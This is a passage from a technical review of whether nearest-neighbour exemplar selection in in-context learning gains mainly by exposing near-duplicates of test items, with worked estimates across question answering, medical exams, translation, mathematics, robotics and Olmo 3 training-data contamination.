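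Fine-tuning on the most similar exemplars also produced what Malu and colleagues call blind copying, where a model repeats an exemplar's answer from the prompt even though the exemplar's question has little to do with the test item. One model, asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, returned the first translation in its prompt, the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose". Another, asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil, returned a sentence about a fire at an Iraqi prison. The two English sentences shared only the word "Iraq". The same models, when fine-tuned on contrasting exemplars instead, attempted the right sentence in both cases.

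To measure this tendency, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the test sentence in the prompt, then shuffled the translations so that every sentence had the wrong one. A model that relies on similarity should repeat the translation paired with the paraphrase. The copy score measures how closely the model's output resembles one of the other translations. The score fell during fine-tuning on random or contrasting exemplars and was higher after fine-tuning on similar ones.

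The difference was small, and Malu and colleagues describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test because no user would write one. The score is also flawed because the correct translation is still somewhere in the shuffled prompt, so a model that translates well will produce similar text and appear to be copying. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the models with higher copy scores had learned the translation task least well.

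Blind copying differs from the copying effect that Lyu and colleagues found, in which the model repeats the answer of an exemplar that resembles the test item. Contrasting exemplars reduce blind copying but may strengthen the copying effect. In this training regime, the researchers added a paraphrase of the test sentence, with its correct translation, to up to a tenth of the training prompts to teach the model to use a closely related example when a user supplies one. Without these paraphrases, accuracy fell on test items that had a very close exemplar. But when paraphrases of all the training sentences were available and every prompt used the most similar exemplars, accuracy dropped sharply on items without a close match, because the model could copy answers from its training prompts without learning to translate.

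## Nearest-neighbour exemplars in question answering and table description

Liu and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour selection for GPT-3 under the name KATE and compared it with random selection on five benchmarks. Three of these are the question sets that Lewis and colleagues audited, in which about three in ten test questions repeat a training question. Some of KATE's advantage may therefore come from near-duplicates in the prompt. Liu and colleagues did not score the repeated questions separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect.

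| Benchmark | Exemplar pool | Exemplars per prompt | Evaluated on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 79,000 questions | 64 | Test set |
| WebQuestions | 3,400 questions | 64 | Test set |
| TriviaQA | 78,800 questions | 10 | Development set |
| ToTTo (table descriptions) | 120,000 tables | 2 | Development set |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 67,000 items from SST-2 | 3 | Test set |

GPT-3 could read at most 2,048 tokens at once, so prompts with longer items held fewer exemplars.

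Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the encoder RoBERTa-large. The plain version had learned only from general text. The second had further training on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The third also learned from sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning.

### Gains over random exemplars

Each score below is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The random row averages five draws, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less.

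| Method | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random exemplars | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| KATE, plain encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| KATE, trained on inference pairs | 40.8 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| KATE, also trained on similarity ratings | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
| Copy baseline, plain encoder | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

KATE with the third encoder gained 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.2 on WebQuestions and 3.2 on TriviaQA. It also beat the fine-tuned T5-11B, which scored 36.6 on Natural Questions and 44.7 on WebQuestions. Both systems had access to the whole labelled training set, including near-duplicates.

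Training the encoder further improved results on all three question sets, as one would expect if finding paraphrases matters. With the plain encoder, KATE did worse than random selection on TriviaQA, so similar exemplars can also lower GPT-3's scores.

The order of the exemplars mattered little. On Natural Questions, KATE scored 41.6 with the most similar exemplar first and 42.8 with it last, next to the test question. Three random orders scored between 42.0 and 42.5. On the other two question sets, putting the most similar exemplar first worked slightly better.

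### Could repeated questions explain the whole gain?

If KATE improved GPT-3's answers only on repeated questions, the improvement on those questions would have to equal the total gain divided by the share of repeated questions. This is 13.0 / 0.325, or 40 points, for Natural Questions and about 33 points for WebQuestions.

For TriviaQA, the same division gives about 10 points, but the two papers may not have used the same questions. Lewis and colleagues audited a test set of 11,313 questions, which they note corresponds to the development set of an earlier version of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues say they used the development set, which they list in their table of dataset sizes as having 8,800 questions. They also report a score of 68.0 for RAG on TriviaQA, where Lewis and colleagues report 56.8, although the two papers agree on RAG's scores for the other two benchmarks. Random splits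 should produce similar shares of repeated questions in either set, so 10 points is still a reasonable guess.

A 40-point improvement is large but possible. Lewis and colleagues' dense copy baseline answers 69.4% of the repeated Natural Questions correctly. If a 40-point improvement brought GPT-3 with KATE to the same score, GPT-3 with random exemplars would have answered about 29% of them correctly, which is close to its average over the whole test.

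Liu and colleagues concluded that their results came from retrieval and GPT-3 working together, not from retrieval alone. Their copy baseline scored only 24.0 on Natural Questions, less than GPT-3 with random exemplars. Taking a majority vote among the answers to the 64 closest questions scored about the same as the copy baseline.

This conclusion is sound, but near-duplicates could still account for the whole gain. A copy baseline has to copy an answer for every question, including the two thirds that have no duplicate, where it is almost always wrong. In the version that Lewis and colleagues tested, repeated questions supplied 22.6 of the 26.7 points. A language model can instead copy an answer when an exemplar matches the question and otherwise rely on its own knowledge.

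Suppose that GPT-3 did exactly this. On repeated questions it would score as well as the copy baseline, and on all others it would score 28.6%, as it did with random exemplars. Its total on Natural Questions would be

0.325 × 69.4 + 0.675 × 28.6 = 41.9,

which is very close to the 41.6 that KATE scored.

| Benchmark | Copy baseline on repeated questions | Predicted total | KATE's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
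| Natural Questions | 69.4 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions | 78.8 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 81.5 | 66.7 | 62.4 |

This is only a consistency check, because a 13-point improvement on every question, repeated or not, would have produced the same total on Natural Questions. The close match is also partly luck, since an error of 3 percentage points in the share of repeated questions would move the prediction by 1.2 points.

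The calculation assumes that KATE makes no difference on questions without a duplicate, that GPT-3 with KATE scores the same as the copy baseline on questions with one, and that GPT-3 with random exemplars scores equally well on both groups. If GPT-3 with random exemplars had instead answered 40% of the questions with a duplicate correctly, copying would explain 9.6 of the 13 points on Natural Questions, and something else would have to explain the other 3.4.

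The same effect could explain why the prediction for TriviaQA is too high. GPT-3 did much better on this benchmark with random exemplars, so seeing the answers could raise its score less. The prediction would match KATE's score if GPT-3 had already answered 72% of the repeated questions correctly and 53% of the rest.

### Later checks on Natural Questions

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.ICL*, checked whether retrieved exemplars contain the test answer. They retrieved one exemplar for each test question and gave it to PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. On Natural Questions, the exemplar's answer matched the correct one for 433 questions (12%). They read 100 of these, and in most the exemplar asked the same question as the test item.

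This confirms that near-duplicates reach the prompt, but 12% is half the score of the copy baseline in the KATE paper. The two studies used different encoders and may have matched answers differently. If 12% is right, copying the closest exemplar's answer could explain at most 12 points of PaLM's score, and fewer points of its gain over random exemplars, since PaLM would answer some of those questions correctly with random exemplars too.

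On the other four datasets that Luo and colleagues tested, the exemplar's answer was right about as often as chance would predict. Retrieval still improved PaLM's results on the three that require multi-step reasoning, so similar exemplars can help without giving away the answer.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, trained their own retriever and classed 12 of their tasks as knowledge-intensive, meaning that they require facts, common sense or complex reasoning. Retrieval helped much less on 11 of these than on the average task. The exception was Natural Questions, where they noticed that some test questions paraphrase training questions. They kept the benchmark because it is widely used and its other questions are still informative. This pattern fits the explanation that near-duplicates inflate the gain from retrieval, but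 Natural Questions also differs from most of the other 11 tasks in that the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one.

The most direct test would compare KATE with random selection on only the questions that have no duplicate. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report this comparison, and no other study is known to. Lewis and colleagues have publicly released the annotations needed for it. Research on retrieving Wikipedia passages already uses these annotations. For example, *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) gives separate results for test questions whose answers do not occur in the training set, because only trained systems can memorise training questions.

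### Table descriptions with familiar and unfamiliar headers

Liu and colleagues report separate ToTTo results for items that resemble the training set and items that don't. Each item is a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted, and the system has to describe those cells in one sentence. BLEU scores the sentence from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with reference sentences.

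Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, divided the test and development tables by their headers, the row and column labels. The overlap subset contains tables whose set of headers also occurs in the training set, and the no-overlap subset contains the rest. They first deleted about 11,000 training items whose headers were rare in the training set but also occurred in the test or development set, which made the two subsets about equal in size.

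| System | All tables | Overlap subset | No-overlap subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, random exemplars | 28.4 | 31.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3, KATE with the plain encoder | 41.0 | 48.4 | 33.6 |
| Gain | 12.6 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Copy baseline | 14.1 | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 41.2 | 46.7 | 35.8 |

The gain was more than twice as large on tables with familiar headers. KATE gained 12.6 points overall, but would have gained only 8.0 if these tables had improved no more than the others, so their extra benefit accounts for a little over a third of the total. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported slightly smaller gains of 16.6 points on tables with familiar headers and 7.3 on the rest.

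The overlap tables are somewhat easier even without nearest-neighbour exemplars. GPT-3 scored 5.6 points higher on them with random exemplars, although two random tables contain little information about the rest of the training set. KATE widened this difference to 14.8 points. The best fine-tuned model that Parikh and colleagues tested had a difference of 17.6 points on the test set, which suggests that retrieval gives GPT-3 an advantage similar to the one other models get from training on similar tables.

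Tables with the same headers can still have different answers, however. One test table lists a basketball player's college averages of 23.5 points, 4.8 rebounds and 2.3 assists over 32 games. KATE retrieved the averages of two other players, Dedric Lawson and Carsen Edwards, each with a sentence that lists points, rebounds and assists in that order. GPT-3 followed this pattern and filled in the right numbers. Copying Lawson's sentence whole would have given the wrong name and statistics, which is why the copy baseline does so badly on ToTTo.

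The borrowed pattern also led GPT-3 to omit that the player appeared in 32 games, a detail in the reference sentence, because neither retrieved sentence gives a number of games. With random exemplars, one about a cycling route and one about colonial administrators in Brunei, its output gave only the points and added a false senior year at the University of Texas.

The no-overlap subset doesn't remove all similarity either. The rule compares whole sets of headers, so a table with columns for games, points, rebounds and assists would not match one with only the last three. Some of the 8-point gain may therefore come from tables that are almost the same. The gain is still the best evidence in the KATE paper that similar exemplars help on items that are less like the training set.

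### Where the remaining gain may come from

Liu and colleagues show three Natural Questions examples where KATE gave a better answer than random selection, and the exemplars helped in a different way each time.

The first question is which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. KATE retrieved a near-duplicate of this question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens", and the reference answer is "Persian garden". The copy baseline would have returned the retrieved answer, which does not match the reference. The baseline can therefore underestimate how much near-duplicates help a model that can adapt an answer.

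In the second, GPT-3 had to name the city whose patron god was Zeus. None of the three printed exemplars contains this question or the reference answer, "Olympia", as its own answer, but one question mentions "the statue of Zeus at Olympia". GPT-3 answered "Olympia" with these exemplars and "Athens" with random ones, so the selected exemplars may have supplied a useful fact.

The third question is where the Dewey decimal system came from, and the expected answer is a person, Melvil Dewey. With random exemplars, GPT-3 answered with the Library of Congress. KATE retrieved questions about where a formula and a dog breed's name came from, and both had people as answers. From these exemplars, GPT-3 learned that such questions in this benchmark call for a person. This is a legitimate use of exemplars, but what GPT-3 learned may not help users who expect a place.

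Three chosen examples can't show how common each kind of help is. General formatting is probably a small part of the help, because random exemplars also show GPT-3 that answers should be short. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) supports this for tasks with a fixed set of labels. It separates picking the right label from staying within the allowed labels and following the required format. Compared with random exemplars, similar ones mainly improved the choice of label and had little effect on the other two.

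Copying labels could not have helped on the film reviews. The exemplars came from SST-2 and the test reviews from IMDB, a different dataset. With the plain encoder, a vote among the labels of the three closest exemplars was right only 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet GPT-3 scored 92.0% with those exemplars and 88.0% on average with random ones. The evidence is modest, because the random draws had a standard deviation of 2.7 points and a lucky draw could have done as well.

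Liu and colleagues also tried an encoder trained on SST-2's labels. KATE's accuracy rose to 93.4%, but the vote alone now reached 92.5%. The encoder had learned to place positive reviews near each other, so the exemplars' labels nearly always gave the answer. An exemplar can therefore reveal a label without being a near-duplicate if the encoder has already learned the task.

### What the pool-size experiment adds

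Liu and colleagues tested how the number of available questions affects KATE by cutting the Natural Questions pool to sizes between 1,000 and 70,000 and retrieving 64 exemplars each time. KATE's score rose with pool size under both encoders they tried. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain relevant exemplars with details that help GPT-3 answer.

Near-duplicates would produce the same trend. If only near-duplicates helped, and every repeated question had the average of 2.8 duplicates in the full training set, KATE's score would rise roughly as follows.

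| Pool size | Test questions with a duplicate in the pool | Predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 29.1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 32.8 |
| 30,000 | 24% | 38.4 |
| 70,000 | 32% | 41.8 |

The predictions use the same assumptions as the consistency check. In reality, some questions have many duplicates and others only one, which would make the scores for smaller pools a little lower.

A rising curve therefore fits both explanations, but the size of the gain with a small pool could help distinguish them. With a pool of 1,000 questions, near-duplicates should add only about half a point, so a much larger gain would have to come from exemplars that are only related to the test question. Liu and colleagues plot their scores without listing the values and discuss only the overall trend.

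*PAQ* (2021) describes a collection of 65 million generated questions with answers, and a system called RePAQ that answers a new question by retrieving similar ones from the collection, without a general language model. When RePAQ was right, the retrieved question was a paraphrase of the test question in 89% of cases, and 9% of test questions were in the collection word for word. Many questions evidently had no usable match even in a collection this large, since in 32% of cases none of the 50 closest entries had the right answer, and the retrieved questions were much less similar to the test question.

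## Nearest-neighbour exemplars in medicine, translation, mathematics and mixed task suites

KATE's largest gain in question answering was on Natural Questions, where near-duplicates could explain the whole gain. If similar exemplars help mainly because some are near-duplicates of the test item, they should help much less on tasks whose test items have no close match in the pool.

Wang and colleagues, who noticed the paraphrased questions in Natural Questions, ran the broadest test of nearest-neighbour exemplars. They gave LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, eight exemplars per prompt on 30 tasks of nine types, drawing the exemplars from one pool of about 6.3 million training items. The model averaged 44.9 with no exemplars, 57.9 with random ones, 62.1 with those ranked most similar by an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, and 66.5 with those chosen by their own trained retriever.

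Wang and colleagues first used LLaMA-7B to rank candidate exemplars by how probable each made the correct answer to a training item. They then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained the retriever to imitate that model without access to the correct answer.

| Type of task | Random | Most similar | Trained retriever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 40.4 | 48.5 | 48.7 |
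| Commonsense | 77.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 67.2 | 64.2 | 70.4 |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50.9 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Paraphrase detection | 56.6 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 58.1 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| Sentiment | 88.8 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| Describing data in words | 47.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Summarisation | 38.9 | 49.3 | 51.1 |

Four of the 30 tasks account for 58% of the gain from plain similarity: AG News (up 22.8 points), Natural Questions (17.9), the Quora question pairs in QQP (17.9) and the inference task SNLI (14.7). The other 26 tasks gained an average of 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues count AG News as summarisation, although the task is to name an article's topic, and it accounts for most of the rise in the summarisation row.

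AG News and Natural Questions together account for about a third of the gain, and both have many test items that closely match training items. On AG News, Narnoli and Surdeanu found that copying the label of the closest training item is right 85% of the time. On Natural Questions, the trained retriever did no better than plain similarity (39.1 against 39.4), and word matching reached 37.6. Such similar scores would be expected if most of the gain came from near-duplicates, which share so many words that any of these methods can find them.

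The trained retriever helped most on inference. On SNLI, which has three possible labels, LLaMA-7B scored 43.7% with random exemplars, 58.4% with the most similar and 82.0% with those the retriever chose. Near-duplicates probably don't explain the gain from 58.4% to 82.0%, since selecting by similarity alone should have found them too. The retriever may instead have learned to recognise the label. It had been trained on SNLI items, and Wang and colleagues report that its top exemplars often had similar wording or the same label as the test item. When they hid the correct labels from the model that supervised the retriever, the average inference score after one round of training fell from 71.9 to 64.1.

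Liu and colleagues had a similar result. When they used an encoder trained on film-review labels, a vote among the exemplars' labels was nearly as accurate as GPT-3. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a vote, so we can't tell from it how much LLaMA-7B added. But their retriever learned something more general than SNLI's labels. On QNLI, an inference task left out of its training, it raised the score from 56.4 to 69.6, compared with 61.9 for plain similarity.

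### What the exemplars share with the test items

Some retrieved exemplars share text with the test item. In MRPC, a model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. One test item pairs two sentences about when the authorities declare an ozone "episode". The retriever's top exemplar pairs one of these sentences, unchanged, with a third wording of the same fact, and the answer is "yes" for both pairs.

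On MRPC, LLaMA-7B scored 69.1 with no exemplars, 49.5 with random exemplars and 75.3 with exemplars chosen by the trained retriever. The comparison with random exemplars overstates the benefit of retrieval, because about 20 of the 26 points gained only made up for the harm that random exemplars had done.

An exemplar's question can also contain the answer to a test question. One test item in ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, asks for the major cause of seasonal changes, and the answer is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The top exemplar asks what occurs as a result of the Earth's tilt, and its answer is seasonal changes in the climate. An audit for matching answers alone would miss this pair. Such pairs are probably not common in ARC Easy, because the score rose by only about 3 points.

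In other tasks, the exemplar serves as a template, as it did for GPT-3 on ToTTo. For example, in one DART test item, the model must write a sentence about The Mill, a moderately priced coffee shop in the city centre that serves Chinese food. The exemplar describes The Mill as a cheap coffee shop by the river that serves Indian food.

Similar exemplars lowered some scores. Each SQuAD question is about a given passage, and many questions share a passage, so the trained retriever often chose exemplars with little variety. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why the score fell from 64.1 with random exemplars to 57.3 with retrieved ones.

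On WSC273, a pronoun task, selecting exemplars by plain similarity reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 62.6%. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have different answers. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. WSC273 has no training set, so its exemplars came from other datasets. If those contain sentences of the same kind, the answer to the most similar one could easily be wrong for the test item.

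Better retrieval helped stronger models less. The trained retriever beat word matching by an average of 7.4 points with GPT-Neo, 4.2 with LLaMA-13B and only 0.4 with GPT-3.5. On inference, it raised GPT-Neo's score from 47.6 to 71.5, but GPT-3.5's only from 78.1 to 79.6. Wang and colleagues used a different prompt format and fewer test items for GPT-3.5, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, one would expect this pattern if the exemplars were supplying answers that the stronger model could already work out.

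### Medical exams

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used nearest-neighbour selection with GPT-4, a much stronger model than LLaMA-7B. Its method, Medprompt, combines several prompting techniques and needs no extra training on medical data.

1. GPT-4 answers each training question in advance and explains its reasoning. The question enters the exemplar pool only if the answer is correct.
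2. For each test question, an embedding model finds the five closest questions in the pool.
3. GPT-4 reads these five with their explanations, then reasons through the test question.
4. It does this five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA as these techniques were added one by one.

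| Prompt | Accuracy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars | 81.7% | |
| Random exemplars | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Random exemplars with explanations | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour exemplars with explanations | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| The same, with five votes | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Choosing similar exemplars instead of random ones added about one point, or 14 of the 1,273 questions, a gain that could be due to chance. Nori and colleagues credit voting with 2.2 points, which would make the gain from similarity slightly smaller. They also warn that each technique's contribution depends on the order in which the techniques are added.

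GPT-4's high accuracy limits how much near-duplicates could have added to its score. With random exemplars and explanations, it got 12.7% of the questions wrong. If near-duplicated questions were as hard as the rest, then even perfect scores on them would add at most 12.7 points multiplied by their share of the test. Christophe and colleagues flagged 5.7% of MedQA questions, which gives a limit of 0.7 points. This is only a rough guide, because they compared MedQA with a different collection of training data. Even if near-duplicates were as common as in Natural Questions, at 32.5%, the limit would be 4.1 points.

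Step 1 probably lowers the limit further. If GPT-4 can't answer a test question, it will often fail on a near-duplicate too, and Medprompt then removes that near-duplicate from the pool. The pool therefore loses many of the exemplars whose answers GPT-4 would gain most from copying.

Before developing Medprompt, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until the end. Across nine medical benchmarks, GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they used during development and 91.3% on the held-out questions. This is good evidence that they had not overfitted the prompt to the development questions.

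The check on held-back questions does not measure similarity between the exemplar pool and the test set. Suppose 30% of all the test questions had a near-duplicate in the pool, and this raised the score by 5 points. The held-back questions are a random sample, so about 30% of them would have a near-duplicate too, and their score would also be about 5 points higher. The check would show no difference between the two groups. To detect the effect of near-duplicates, Nori and colleagues would have had to split the questions by similarity to the pool.

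Exemplars have not always helped on MedQA. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, applies Medprompt's main techniques to LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model scored highest, at 64.0%, when it reasoned step by step without exemplars. Every version with exemplars scored lower, whether or not they were retrieved.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers, did not need exemplars either. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA without exemplars, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt, and that giving it five exemplars lowered its score. These results concern the value of exemplars in general and don't compare similar exemplars with random ones.

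### Translation from a noisy pool

Moslem and colleagues got much better translations from GPT-3.5 by putting similar sentences from a translation memory into its prompt. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, found no such benefit with PaLM. They chose five example translations per sentence, either at random or by similarity, from pools of 40 million or more sentence pairs, many of them collected from the web. They also tried random examples from smaller, cleaner pools made up mostly of older news test sets.

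The scores below are from BLEURT, a trained model that rates how well a translation matches a reference. Each score for random selection is the median of five runs.

| Direction | Year of test set | Large pool, random | Large pool, nearest neighbours | Cleaner pool, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 2021 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| German to English | 2021 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
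| English to Chinese | 2021 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Chinese to English | 2021 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| English to French | 2014 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| French to English | 2014 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 77.2 |

Nearest neighbours did worse than random examples from the same pool in all six directions. Professional translators who marked errors in the German and Chinese translations also preferred the random examples, though only barely for English to German. That direction is also less clear on BLEURT, where the five random runs averaged 71.8, below the 73.0 for nearest neighbours. The average is almost 2 points below the median, so at least one random run must have been much worse than the others.

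Vilar and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the pool. Some of its sentences are paired with text that isn't their translation, and the search can still select these pairs because it compares only the source sentences. They examined cases where the two methods differed most. In one, the search had found correct translations about football, and PaLM translated better than it did with random examples. In another, the examples were on the right topic but all had the wrong translations, and PaLM's output contained text that was not in the source.

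Random selection is also likely to pick some bad pairs, but rarely five at once. If one pair in ten were bad, five independent draws would all be bad in only one prompt in 100,000. Vilar and colleagues noticed that when one nearest neighbour was bad, the others tended to be bad too, perhaps because the errors are concentrated in particular documents or topics. In the extreme case, where the five neighbours are always all good or all bad, one prompt in ten would contain only bad examples.

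Noise explains why similar examples could do harm, but not why they failed to help in the cleaner pool, where nearest neighbours and random examples scored almost the same for English to German (both 74.8) and German to English (75.8 and 75.9). This pool had only about 12,000 sentences for German, so even the closest may not have been very similar to the test sentence. The German test sentences also come from 2021 news, while the pool's news test sets end in 2020, so near-duplicates are probably rare. They are more common in translation memories, because clients often send new documents that resemble their old ones.

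Vilar and colleagues measured overlap between the test sets and PaLM's training data by searching that data for runs of 15 tokens from the reference translations. For French to English, 69.2% of the 2014 test set had no such match, compared with at least 97.9% of each 2021 test set. These figures do not show whether a test sentence has a near-duplicate in the pool of examples.

### Mathematics and newer models

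In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked solutions still help newer models solve maths problems. They used school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. For each test problem, they selected eight training problems at random, by similarity or with one of five more complex methods.

They first had to correct a scoring error. Some widely used evaluation programs take the last number in a model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem. Models without exemplars had been told to put the answer in a box, but they often wrote other numbers after it, so the programs marked correct answers as wrong. Exemplars appeared to improve the models' reasoning because they showed the models how to end with the answer.

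With the error fixed, the stronger models mostly did as well or better without exemplars, regardless of selection method. A few settings beat the zero-shot score on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or three of the 1,319 test problems. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better as exemplars than the standard ones, but rarely beat using no exemplars.

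Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, did benefit. This helps reconcile the results with earlier studies in which retrieval improved performance on maths. Cheng and colleagues tested only models released in 2024 or earlier. Current models are much better at maths and probably have even less to gain from exemplars on these two benchmarks.

The stronger models seem to have made little use of the exemplars. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the exemplars' tokens with "XXX", accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B's sometimes rose slightly. A model that doesn't use its exemplars can't copy from them, so near-duplicates in the pool would not inflate its score. But most of these exemplars were presumably not near-duplicates of the test problem, so the experiment doesn't show that the same models would make little use of an exemplar that contained the test problem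 and its answer.

Exemplars can still make a large difference in classification. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* reports that four nearest-neighbour exemplars raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five classification tasks from 50.1% to 73.4%. Much of this gain came from AG News, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 90.3%. The model can probably tell sports from business without exemplars, so they may mainly have shown it how to use the four labels.

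The same exemplars can make a small model much worse. Llama3.2-1B classified 89.7% of the film reviews in SST-2 correctly with no exemplars, but 72.1% with the single closest exemplar and 58.8% with four. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the closest exemplar in SST-2 has the right label 68% of the time, so a model that simply copied that label would score close to what Llama3.2-1B did with one exemplar.

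Four nearest neighbours gave average accuracies of 84.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 85.6% with Qwen3.8-Flash, both models from 2026. When a small model picked the most useful exemplars from the 20 nearest, these rose by 1.8 and 1.0 points. The comparison has no random exemplars, so it can't show whether similarity itself still helps these models. It suggests that the most similar of the 20 exemplars are not always the most useful.

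### Robots that reuse recorded movements

Robotics benchmarks test more directly how far copying can go. In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a bottle on a rack. Developers train models on recorded demonstrations of these tasks, then test them on the same tasks from a fixed set of starting positions. The best models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a system that chooses movements without a trained model. It stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, along with the movements that followed each moment. During a test, it repeatedly compares the current camera images, arm position and instruction with the stored ones. It then carries out a weighted average of the movements that followed the 13 closest matches, which must all come from different demonstrations.

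This retrieval system succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 trials. It succeeded 78.6% of the time when it used only the closest match, which makes it a copy baseline. The best of nine trained models reached 97.7%, and three of the nine did worse than the full retrieval system.

Success also rose with the size of the pool. The system succeeded in 77.4% of trials with 10% of the demonstrations, 82.6% with a quarter and 88.5% with half. A system can therefore achieve most of the score on LIBERO by reusing recorded movements, provided it has enough recordings.

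This doesn't prove that the trained models work by copying. But Grachev and colleagues found that the models' movements were at least as close to a training example as the movements in new human demonstrations were. They recommend that developers report a retrieval baseline alongside a model's score, to help distinguish memorisation from generalisation.

The system also did well when the researchers changed details such as the camera angle, lighting or layout, though its success rate fell to 82.4%. Seven of the nine trained models did worse under the same changes. Grachev and colleagues caution that these changes mostly leave the required movements the same, and that retrieval can't produce behaviour unlike anything in its store. Retrieval may still be enough for a robot that repeats the same few jobs in one workplace.

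In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a trained robot model that uses demonstrations as exemplars. For each of 19 LIBERO tasks, they gave it five of 20 available demonstrations at a time. The robot succeeded in 55.7% of trials with the five whose images looked most like the test scene, 55.5% with five random ones, and 66.4% with the five that had worked best in earlier trials from other starting positions.

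These results are compatible with the success of Grachev and colleagues' system. All 20 demonstrations showed the right task, so even a random choice of five gave the robot relevant exemplars, and at each step the model still retrieved the most similar moments from those five. When Li and colleagues swapped in demonstrations of a different task, success on the tasks the model had trained on fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. Choosing by similarity usually found demonstrations of the right task, but not when two tasks took place in the same scene. In one such pair, only about half of the five most similar demonstrations showed the right task, no better than chance.

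## Similar items in the model's training data

Fixed or randomly selected exemplars keep most near-duplicates of a test question out of the prompt, but similar items in the model's training data can still inflate its score. Hernández López and colleagues measured this effect by training each code model twice, which would cost far too much with a large language model. Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark items, then trained the finished model further on such duplicates to see how its scores changed.

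### What the Olmo 3 corpus contains

Olmo 3's developers first trained it on several terabytes of general text. They then trained it on 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from its grade. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of the general text and all the later data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

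1. They embedded the text in chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens, which took about two days on eight H100 chips.
2. They computed the cosine similarity between each benchmark item and every chunk.
3. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took 100 candidates from each of five datasets (two of general text and three of later training data). These were either the 100 closest chunks or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%.
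4. The two language-model judges described earlier decided which candidates were semantic duplicates.

Researchers found a semantic duplicate among the closest candidates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, though the CodeForces figure is less certain. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

The largest group of these duplicates, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, consists of different problems that the same algorithm solves. Verbatim restatements and paraphrases make up 25% and 22%. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. Many programming textbooks also teach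 this algorithm, and a reader who defines leakage as exposure to the test question itself would count far fewer cases.

A duplicate of a benchmark problem in the training data can contain an error. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the matching training item is a C function that multiplies by (4/3). In C, 4/3 is integer division and gives 1, so the function returns three quarters of the correct volume.

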